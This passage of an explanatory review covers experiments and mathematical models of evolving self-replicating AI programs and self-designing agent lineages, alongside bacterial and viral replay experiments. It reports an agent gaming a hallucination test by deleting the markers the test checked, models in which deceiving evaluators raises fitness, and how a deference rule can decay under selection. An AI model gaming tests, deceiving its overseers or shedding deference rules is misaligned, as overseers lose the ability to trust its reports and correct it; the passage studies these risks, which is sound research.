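### Sixteen generations of better copying

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started with a genome that copied badly. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Forty-eight of the genome's lines set features of the new model, such as its size and how fast it learned. Damage to these lines didn't harm the rest of the program, so mutations could change the model gradually instead of breaking it.

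Each generation had room for 100 models, and each model could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations for its own training and for producing offspring, at one trillion per offspring. The ancestor's training used 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The computer pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 at random, without evaluating them. In the first few generations, so many genomes were broken that only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

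Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations caused this rise. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines at once.

- The first made the model slightly larger. Training then cost more, so a model could afford 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies instead of 2.
- The second made the model learn 2.5 times as fast, which also made training cheaper. A model with both mutations produced 25 offspring, of which 21 were exact.

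By the last generation, all 88 working models carried both mutations. The lineage's own copying errors drove this takeover, and nobody compared the models or chose the best. But Hintze reports only one such population, so a takeover in another might be slower or involve different mutations.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents according to how quickly they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant had lost the lines of code that set its training, so it barely trained at all, and by generation 17 it accounted for 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Fitness depends on viable successors, so a rule that rewards only speed can eliminate the lineage it favours. In the budget experiment, a model that barely trained would have had more offspring but gained nothing from them.

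### What selection preserves

Most real systems carry information for purposes other than copying. Hintze therefore gave three genomes different kinds of content and followed one lineage of each, keeping only the better offspring at every step.

The first genome carried a short story that had no effect on the model. Selection favoured copying accurately with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The model lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, because it could memorise a single text without one. Meanwhile, over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original.

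The second genome carried 100 questions with their answers, and the model learned to answer them during training. Its ability to answer them did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. At that rate, half of the lines would have mutated after about 690 steps. Copying did not improve in this lineage either.

The third genome carried 64 letters that controlled a simulated paddle. The paddle had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and because it had a blind spot, it had to remember what it had seen. Here selection depended on the score. The ancestor got 47.5 per cent of the trials right, about as many as random letters would. After eight steps the lineage had passed 77.5 per cent, the best possible score without memory, and after 107 steps it had a perfect score.

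It improved this fast because its training deliberately blurred the 64 letters, so the controller varied among offspring while most of the copying code stayed intact. The rest of the genome still drifted. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for copying, but selection did not remove it in this lineage. At step 97, the part that produced variation in the controller also mutated and could no longer write three of the 12 letters it used.

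The copying machinery can therefore stay intact while everything that does not help with copying decays. In a lineage like this, a rule requiring a machine to defer to people would be as vulnerable as the story, unless following the rule affected which offspring survived or something repaired the rule. The kind of error correction that Freitas and Merkle recommend could repair it, as long as the lineage kept the error correction. The controller lineage shows that selection can also preserve a useful function through many generations of imperfect copying.

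### Meltdown, freezing and stalling

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried letting models pass on their weights directly. The weights produced a short program that copied them, changed a few at random and saved the result as a new model. The same program contained a controller for the falling-blocks task, and models that scored better on the task had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

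None of the populations came close to a perfect controller. The ancestor handled half the trials correctly, and working models in later generations averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, about one of a model's 10,761 weights changed per copy, and most populations died out. Copying code made up about 70 per cent of the program the weights produced, so mutations that changed this program mostly damaged its ability to copy. Harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them, which biologists call mutational meltdown.

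Twelve populations at this rate survived because they stopped mutating. Changes in the models' weights had altered two characters of the copying program, so the computer ignored the instruction to mutate. Models with this change had no offspring with fatal mutations, so they took over. All 12 populations arrived at the change independently. Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting any model identical to its parent reproduce, but all 80 populations under that rule died out.

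Exact copying can therefore be a product of selection as well as of design. Organisms also tend to evolve lower mutation rates, but their rates never reach zero, as software's can, because accurate copying uses resources and chance limits how far selection can improve it. A population that stops mutating produces reliable offspring now but loses later adaptations, because selection cannot act on improvements that do not yet exist. It might still lose to a lineage that kept adapting, if one entered the same environment.

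### The cost of copying a capable model

The models that evolved were thousands of times smaller than useful language models. To test whether a useful one could reproduce, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is among the smallest pre-trained models. Its training text, about 36 trillion tokens, is far too large to store in a genome. The model has no access to that text, so it has to train its child on text it generates itself.

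Hintze first trained the parent to write out a genome, which it could not otherwise do, and then trained a new model on the parent's output. After 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes that this child wrote out worked, and many were exact. Its knowledge lagged far behind, and after 2 billion tokens its advantage over guessing on seven standard tests was only about a third of the parent's. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's advantage, but the data also fit steady further improvement. The child lost most on kinds of text that the parent rarely produced unprompted, and Hintze expects each later generation to lose more.

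Training that child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a consumer graphics card. A better one, trained on 10 billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days. Hintze calculates that training a population of 100 of these on one consumer card would take about four and a half years, and concludes that evolving such a population is currently infeasible.

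That is true for a hobbyist but less so for a company. At the same rental price, 100 children at 10 days each would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 per generation. The loss of knowledge and the size of the model are more serious obstacles. The smallest model that wrote a working genome in Hintze's tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, and would cost far more to copy this way.

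Copying the weights and training the copy further would avoid much of this cost, because the copy would start with everything its parent had learned. Developers on Hugging Face already do this by hand. Hintze did not test whether a model could do it without a developer, passing to each copy a set of training texts that varied and underwent selection. Hintze considers this the remaining route for large models, but expects the result to look more like deliberate self-modification than Darwinian evolution.

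Very small replicators are a more immediate concern because evolving them takes so little computing power that it can be done today. Hintze warns that someone could select them for breaking into computers instead of catching blocks.

### What the experimenters supplied

Each of these populations changed without anyone choosing the winning program, but the experimenters provided the conditions under which it could win:

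| Experiment | First replicator | Environment | Limit on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Ray wrote it | A simulated computer with an error-tolerant language and rules for deleting programs | 60,000 instructions of memory, and shared processor time |
| Avida | The researchers started with a hand-written one | A similar computer that rewarded nine functions | 3,600 places, and shared processor time |
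| BFF soup | It arose from random programs | A language with simple copying commands, and random pairing | A fixed number of 64-byte programs |
| Hintze's population of 100 | Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it | Software that ran each genome, trained the model and sampled its offspring | 100 places, and a fixed computing budget |

Only the BFF soup produced its own ancestor. None arose in SUBLEQ, which shows how much the result depended on the choice of language. The fixed limits were also a large part of why faster copiers took over, because a program could spread only by using space that another program might have had.

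Ray and Hintze deliberately contained their programs. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on a real one might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Hintze's models had no network access and could not read one another's files. No program in these experiments could obtain another computer, pay for electricity or repair a processor, so selection could not favour programs that did.

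## When selection settles among machines that design their successors

Hintze's programs varied because of copying errors. An AI system that designs its own successor makes deliberate changes, and the successor may have little in common with it. The usual mathematics of evolution assumes small, reversible changes. Harris replaced those changes with design and worked out when selection would still make a population settle.

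### A tree of designs

The model begins with one program, which proposes successors, which propose their own, and so on without end. The possible histories form a tree. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris assumes that no design comes up twice.

Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. These follow from its code, and humans do not control them. Humans do control fitness, which here means how much computing power they allocate to a program's successors. They might base it on the program's results at some task or on their own impression of it. Let yₘ(t) be the computing power that runs program m in generation t, fₘ the program's fitness, and Qₙₘ the probability that it proposes program n. Then

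yₙ(t + 1) = Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 proposes one successor three-quarters of the time and another a quarter of the time. One unit of computing power on the parent becomes 1.5 units on the more likely successor and 0.5 on the other. Because successors can differ so much from their parents, Fisher's theorem no longer guarantees that mean fitness rises.

### Judging a program by its descendants

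A program that wins plenty of computing power now may still design poor successors. Harris therefore measures long-run success over a whole lineage. Start with one unit of computing power on program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total that its descendants have s generations later. Each generation multiplies this total by the descendants' average fitness at the time. The lineage exponent is the average growth factor in the long run:

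gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of √(1 × 4) = 2. Its ordinary average is 2.5, but it still loses to a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2. Within a single generation, only the ordinary average matters, so a few excellent successors can make up for many failures.

Under the takeover criterion, if all programs are divided into two groups and one has a larger exponent, that group's share of the population approaches 100 per cent. With exponents of 2.2 and 2, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by a factor of about 1.1 per generation, so the first group goes from half of the population to 99 per cent in about 48 generations.

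Equal exponents don't determine the outcome. A lineage whose fitness is always 1 eventually displaces one whose fitness is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, although both have an exponent of 1. Some lineages have no exponent. Suppose a lineage's fitness is 1 for 4 generations, 2 for 16, 1 for 256, 2 for about 65,000, and so on. Each stretch is much longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the average growth factor keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 2. If this lineage competed with one whose fitness was always 1.5, each would nearly take over in turn, forever.

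Harris also works through a tree that does settle. Every program proposes two successors with equal probability, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The starting program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The change in fitness then halves at each step, to 0.25, then 0.125. Each program's label records its path from the start, with 1 for a step up and 0 for a step down. Program 110 has a fitness of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 1.625.

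In this tree, a program's lineage exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. For the starting program and any program containing only 1s, that limit is 2. A single 0 lowers the limit permanently, because the remaining steps are too small to recover the loss. The fitness of program 0's descendants can approach 1 but never exceed it. The descendants of program 1 therefore make up 50 per cent of the population in the first generation, 75 per cent in the second, 90 per cent in the third and about 96 per cent in the fourth.

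The same thing happens at every later fork. Program 1110 has a fitness of about 1.81, far above the starting program's, but its descendants cannot exceed 1.875, so they are eventually outnumbered by the descendants of 1111. In the distant future, nearly every program descends from 1, from 11, from 111 and so on. Programs still vary because many have recently stepped down, but those side branches keep dying out.

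Developers of self-improving coding agents have reached a similar idea. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine uses agents' own benchmark scores to choose which ones to modify next, whereas a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses the scores of their descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how much further it can improve. However, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can score only existing descendants. A lineage exponent depends on every future generation, so nobody can measure it directly.

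### Survival of the flattest

Biologists already knew that when mutations are common, how well a design's altered copies work can matter more than how fast the design copies itself. They picture fitness as height in a landscape where similar designs lie close together. A design on a tall, narrow peak copies itself fast, but most of its altered copies land on low ground. A design on a lower, broader peak copies itself more slowly, but its altered copies work almost as well as the original. If copying is inaccurate enough, the population on the broad peak grows faster, an effect called survival of the flattest.

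Harris gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. Let d be the number of traits that mutate, and let ν be the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. The population's long-run growth factor is then

λ = maximum fitness × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Suppose there are two traits, a narrow peak with a maximum fitness of 2, and a peak ten times as wide with a maximum of 1.2:

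| Typical mutation size | Growth on the tall, narrow peak | Growth on the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the narrow peak's width | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| A tenth of that | 1.81 | 1.19 |

Without mutation, only the height of the peak matters, as *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) shows for a continuous-time version.

Experiments have confirmed the effect. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. The populations in each pair had the same ancestor, but one evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these programs compete, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough.

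Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal in a virus that infects animals. One population copied itself faster, but the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage to it as to the other. The faster population won under normal conditions, but the other, more robust population won when the researchers added more than about 30 micrograms per millilitre of a chemical that causes mutations. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a similar result in viroids, tiny RNA molecules that infect plants, with ultraviolet light causing the mutations.

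Selection does not always favour flat fitness peaks. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every competition but one, and the steep population that lost was close to its error threshold. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that crossing the error threshold is a case of survival of the flattest. On their account, selection still operates when a population loses its best design, but it favours the mutants because their copies are less likely to be worse than their parents.

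This complicates Freitas and Merkle's advice to make machines brittle. Brittle machines whose copying became unreliable could lose to slower machines that tolerate errors and can therefore evolve. Harris does not apply the formula to self-designing AI, because the formula assumes that a mutation and its reverse are equally likely.

### Why fitness can fall to zero

Control over computing power does not ensure progress, because people can only choose among the designs that programs propose. Suppose every program proposes a single successor with half its own fitness. Fitness then falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on toward zero, and people never have a better program to choose. Harris accepts that it seems odd for an AI system to design worse successors, but points out that a temporary loss might be necessary for later success.

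Real developers would go back to an earlier version, but the tree allows this only if a program can propose a copy of itself. Harris therefore considers a condition called η-preservation, in which every program has at least a fixed probability η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under this condition, if no reachable program has a fitness above f\*, the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η × f\*.

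That floor can be very low, and mean fitness may never settle. In one example, the main line of programs always has a fitness of 1, but half of each program's successors go to side branches whose fitness alternates between 0 and, say, 0.5. Mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 0.5, which equals the floor.

### What locked copies guarantee

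A stronger condition does make fitness settle. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever proposes more locked copies of itself. Under η-locking, every program proposes a locked copy of itself with a probability of at least η, where η can be small but must be above zero and the same for all programs. Suppose also that fitness is bounded, and let f\* be the lowest ceiling that no reachable program exceeds. As long as f\* is above zero, Harris proves that:

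- mean fitness converges to f\*;
- the share of programs with a fitness within any chosen distance of f\*, however small, approaches 100 per cent;
- locked copies take over the population.

The proof applies the takeover criterion. If η = 0.1 and f\* = 2, for example, the threshold can be set at 1.9, just below the ceiling. The first group contains all locked copies with a fitness above 1.9, and the second contains every other program. The second group cannot grow by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Members with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot exceed that rate. Any member with a higher fitness is unlocked, so at least 10 per cent of its successors are locked copies that join the first group. At most 90 per cent of 2, or 1.8, remain in the second group.

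Because 2 is the lowest possible ceiling, some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation and never rejoin the second group. The locked group therefore takes over, and mean fitness ends up at 1.9 or more. The same argument works for thresholds of 1.99, 1.999 and so on, so mean fitness must converge to 2.

New designs don't change this outcome, because f\* already accounts for every design the programs could ever propose. But the theorem doesn't determine which programs win, and very different programs can have the same fitness. Harris notes that the mix of lineages may never settle even when fitness does. A different starting program could also have a different fitness ceiling.

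The model also sets no limit on how long convergence can take. If a locked design starts with a billionth of the population and grows 1 per cent faster per generation than everything else, it needs about 2,080 generations to reach half. The model leaves out drift, which could easily eliminate a design that rare.

The result does not hold without a ceiling on fitness. A new unlocked program can then be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors outnumber all the accumulated locked copies. Suppose 10 per cent of those successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are an even fitter program, and 89 per cent do not work. Nearly 89 per cent of the next generation then does not work, and this can happen repeatedly while mean fitness rises without limit. Humans could impose a ceiling by capping the computing power that any program's successors receive.

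Real lineages can come close to these conditions. In 12 of Hintze's populations, models that had stopped mutating took over. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents that can become parents again (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025). The archive protects past gains much as locked copies do, but its agents are not locked, because their successors are modified versions of them.

### When fitness is not usefulness

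Harris allows equally fit programs to differ in how useful they are to people, and looks at the average usefulness at each fitness level. If that average is bounded and has no sudden jumps, then under η-locking and bounded fitness, expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness at f\*.

That average may be poor. Suppose fitness is a test score, and programs become more useful as their scores rise to 90 but less useful above 90, because they can score higher only by exploiting flaws in the test. Selection will still push scores past 90.

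Rare disasters are a separate problem, because the share of low-fitness programs approaches zero but need not reach it. If one program in a million does a trillion units of harm, the average harm is still a million units per program. When the possible harm has no limit, expected usefulness can go to minus infinity while fitness converges to its maximum.

Harris then supposes that programs can gain computing power by misleading their evaluators:

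fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If the two traits evolve independently and the conditions for convergence hold, their contributions to fitness both rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3, fully capable programs that also deceive have a fitness of 1.8, and equally capable honest ones have 1.5. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, or about sixfold in ten generations.

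Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. In practice, exploiting tests may be hard to separate from deceiving people. Lo and Zhao report that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (claiming to have used tools it had not) by removing the markers the test relied on for detection. No human judged the result, but anyone who trusted the score would have been misled.

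### Lineages that share what they learn

In Harris's model, AI systems do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to one another or to people. They also cannot combine code from different lineages or reuse parts of earlier systems. Experimental coding agents already do some of these things. In *SelfSearch* (2026), separate lineages share records of their discoveries. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that use evidence from other lineages to decide how to change themselves. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions one system that crosses branches of its search tree and another in which the agent that reviews the code evolves along with the agent that writes it.

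When lineages share designs, a good idea can outlive the lineage that produced it, so a lineage exponent no longer shows which ideas will last.

Harris's proofs require each program to have a fixed fitness, but an evolving reviewer can score the same program differently over time. Fitness can also depend on which other programs are common, which can produce cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Locked copies would not stop these cycles, because a locked copy of rock still loses when paper is common.

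Humans may also give up some of their control over fitness. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* explores whether agents can inspect several modifications and merge the compatible ones without testing the results on any task. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) reports that many systems still have fixed rules for accepting changes, even when the agents can rewrite much of their own code.

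### Selection, learning and search at different speeds

Lo and Zhao compare Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution in a much simpler model with only two actions. Suppose, for example, that each generation is either windy or sunny for everyone, and each machine commits in advance to wind or solar power. Machines that chose correctly leave m copies each, and the others leave none. If the chance of wind is p and a fraction f of a lineage chooses wind, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in a windy generation and m(1 − f) in a sunny one. A lineage that relied entirely on wind would die out in the first sunny generation. In the long run, the lineage that grows fastest is the one that chooses wind as often as wind occurs (f = p).

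Lo and Zhao define regret as the growth that a lineage loses by having a different mix:

regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Information theorists call this quantity relative entropy and use it to measure how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the chance of wind is 60 per cent and only 40 per cent of the machines use wind, regret is 0.081, so the lineage typically grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Near the best mix, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

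Now suppose the chance of wind has just risen from 40 to 60 per cent. One machine in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right mix, and the rest belong to a lineage with the old one. In the Darwinian case, neither lineage changes its mix. In the Lamarckian case, learning closes 10 per cent of the outdated lineage's gap to the right mix in each generation. In the agent-directed case, each variant first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and the best one then learns as before. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories of each kind:

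| Type of evolution | Generations until regret falls to 1% of its initial level | Generations until it falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Making the right mix ten times rarer at the start adds about 28 generations to the Darwinian times but hardly affects the others.

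This ranking holds only if learning is fairly effective. With these numbers, Lo and Zhao's proof that Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run applies only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1 per cent, longer than selection alone would take. Slow learning weakens selection by making the two lineages more alike, and it reduces regret too slowly to compensate.

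When learning is fast, the outdated lineage corrects itself before the better one can displace it, so the population converges without a takeover. The two lineages then grow at the same rate, and their shares stop changing. Design can therefore produce the same behaviour throughout a population while removing the differences that selection acts on.

The advantage of search partly reflects the generous assumptions that every variant is an improvement and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. In reality, many redesigns would make a machine worse. On the other hand, the effectiveness of learning and search is held constant, whereas a real system might get better at improving itself.

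### Faster search for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also prove what happens if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose it rewards machines for approaching 50 per cent wind when the best mix is 60 per cent. By the evaluator's measure, the agents improve as fast as they would with the right target, and generating more variants still speeds them up. But their true regret levels off at about 0.02, so they keep losing about 2 per cent of their potential growth per generation.

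The weather still determines how many copies each machine leaves, so selection favours the lineage with the right mix. That lineage grows about 2 per cent faster, but if it starts at one in 10,000, it needs roughly 460 generations to reach half the population. The agents get very close to the wrong target in about ten generations. Selection takes even longer to correct smaller errors. With a target of 58 per cent, the agents lose only about 0.08 per cent of their growth per generation, and the better lineage needs about 11,000 generations to reach half the population.

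This correction works only if some machines still have the right mix and something other than the evaluator determines which machines multiply. In Lo and Zhao's model, wind and sun determine which machines multiply. In Harris's model, humans allocate the computing power, so they could easily use the same flawed test both to guide redesign and to decide which programs get successors. Programs with the right behaviour would then score lower, receive less computing power and lose their share of the population. With locked copies and a ceiling on scores, the population would converge on the highest possible score and stay there until someone changed the test.

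## Whether separate histories reach the same end

Harris's theorem leaves open whether separate histories would end with the same programs, so how often they do is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers have debated the question since the 1980s and have found ways to rerun evolution from the same starting point.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again," he concluded. He based this on fossils from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Many kinds of animal body existed then and few survived, but Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* explains that he compared mass extinctions to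 lotteries. If *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal, had died out, there might have been no vertebrates.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises the argument that life on Earth has a finite set of niches, and that the problems they pose have a finite number of engineering solutions. Separate lineages should therefore keep finding the same solutions. Mammals evolved sabre teeth at least five times, and several unrelated groups of plants evolved pitchers that trap insects.

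Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, explain that such lists cannot settle the question because nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. One could just as easily list animals that evolved only once, such as elephants, octopuses and chameleons. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, yet its birds and insects did not evolve into close copies of mammals elsewhere, and it had kiwis, moas and flightless parrots instead.

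Blount and colleagues also note that Gould described two different experiments. In one, history restarts from exactly the same point, so only later chance events can change the outcome. In the other, history restarts from a slightly different point. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is an example of the first, and two groups of machines with slightly different mixes of connectors are an example of the second.

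### Function, form and mechanism

Whether two histories reach the same end depends on how closely one compares the results. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood, dig them out and eat them. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. These body parts serve the same function but differ in form, partly because birds had no teeth or fingers to adapt and primates had no beaks.

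Separate histories can also produce the same form through different mechanisms. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits may evolve through different genetic changes, and that a lineage's past may determine which of those changes are available to it.

The same distinction applies to self-sufficient machinery. Any lineage that lasts must get energy, so lineages are almost certain to converge on that function. But they need not build the same kind of power station, let alone run it with the same software. Landry's conclusion requires convergence on something more specific than function, because the machinery's effect on people depends on how it gets its energy. For example, reactors that heat the whole planet and solar panels in orbit could supply the same amount of power but affect people differently.

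### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest experiment on this question began on 24 February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a flask of fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and compare with their descendants. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025, despite pauses for moves and the pandemic.

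The twelve populations have changed in much the same direction. All grow faster than their ancestor when the two compete, and all have larger cells. Beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* reports that in about three-quarters of the populations, separate lineages came to coexist in one flask instead of one taking over.

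The researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria together with a reference strain and dividing one growth rate by the other. Two formulas fit the first 50,000 generations fairly well, where w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

levels off: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

never levels off: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first can never exceed about 1.70. The second has no ceiling but rises ever more slowly, by 46 per cent in the first 10,000 generations and by less than 2 per cent between generations 50,000 and 60,000. It would put fitness at only about 2.25 after a million generations.

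Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested these formulas on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The formula with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 per cent, and the other 3.9 per cent. Twelve populations can move in the same direction for decades without reaching an endpoint, even in an environment that hardly changes, and no version of the bacterium has resisted every new mutant.

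Small differences in fitness between the populations have also persisted. But in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) found that the ranking depends on how fitness is measured. When they recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation, the long-term rise looked the same, but the order of the populations changed at almost every time point, and a different population was fittest overall.

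These are also gains in competitive ability, which need not make a population more productive. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations, when grown on their own, produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did.

Selection can reduce the differences left by separate histories. After 2,000 generations on glucose, Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each of the twelve populations, founded three new populations from each, and grew all 36 on maltose instead. The new populations differed greatly in fitness at first, because adapting to glucose had by chance prepared some of them better than others. Within 1,000 generations their fitness had become much more alike. Similar experiments found less convergence, and Blount and colleagues conclude that lineages under selection converge less readily the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments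 differed.

### The one population that used citrate

The flasks contain a second food, citrate, that almost none of the bacteria can use. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces it to a 1950 recipe, which included a large amount of citrate to make a penicillin-based laboratory method work better. Laboratories kept the recipe after they stopped using the method, so the medium has about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose.

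*E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, because the gene for the protein that would bring it into the cell is switched off. After about 31,000 generations, a mutation in one population put that gene under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. Further mutations improved the new ability, and the number of cells in that population rose several-fold. When the experiment reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, Barrick reported that the other eleven populations still could not use citrate.

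The ability might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. Zachary Blount and colleagues tested this by using frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its past and letting it evolve again, thousands of times in all. If a single rare mutation were enough, early and late restarts should have been about equally likely to succeed. But citrate use evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later.

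Later work showed that citrate use would have been slightly helpful to the original ancestor, but at that time other mutants were improving so fast on glucose that a rare citrate user would have lost to them. The adaptations to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Some bacteria later adapted to acetate, a waste product of their neighbours, and this made citrate use slightly helpful again. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to evolve better citrate use.

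Critics doubt that the step was as improbable as this suggests. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that when *E. coli* had citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users arose repeatedly, within 12 to 100 generations, by the same kind of genetic change. This is compatible with the replays, because without glucose even a slight ability to use citrate was a huge advantage. The same step can therefore be rare in one environment and common in another, depending, as in Avida, on how much a half-working version helps.

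### Why some replays agree more than others

Viral evolution can repeat itself much more exactly than bacterial evolution. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (Regoes, 2026) followed four separate populations of φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, for 412 generations and traced more than 80,000 genomes. The populations had largely different mixes of genomes, but in several cases the same complete genome evolved in more than one population. Simulations showed that chance alone would not produce so many matches.

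The virus's small genome probably helps separate populations converge. It has about 5,400 letters, so only about 16,000 single-letter changes are possible, compared with nearly 14 million in *E. coli*. The same mutations therefore arise repeatedly in separate populations of the virus.

Whether separate histories reach the same end also depends on how many good solutions there are. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 DNA sequences regulated a gene. Each protein had thousands of peaks, meaning sequences that no small change would improve, but most were weak. Evolution could reach the rare strong peaks more often than they had expected from chance, but it could reach many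 different ones from the same starting sequence. Selection can therefore make a strong result likely without determining which one occurs.

Convergence and dependence on history can even occur in the same genes. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes five populations that received no new food for years. Except in lineages with unusually high mutation rates, most mutations fell in places in the genome that also mutated in other populations. Yet at more than a third of these places, whether a mutation appeared seemed to depend on which mutations came before it.

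### Programs that fight each other

In all these experiments the main challenge stayed the same, but competing machines would face rivals that also improve. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each tries to make the others crash while it keeps running. Unlike the programs in Tierra, warriors can overwrite each other's code.

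Kumar and colleagues made 96 runs, each starting from a different warrior written by a person. In each run, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and a computer kept those that did best against the starting warrior. The computer added the winner to the list of opponents, and in the next round it searched for a warrior that could do well against the whole list. To keep the search from getting stuck, it grouped warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and saved the best in each group.

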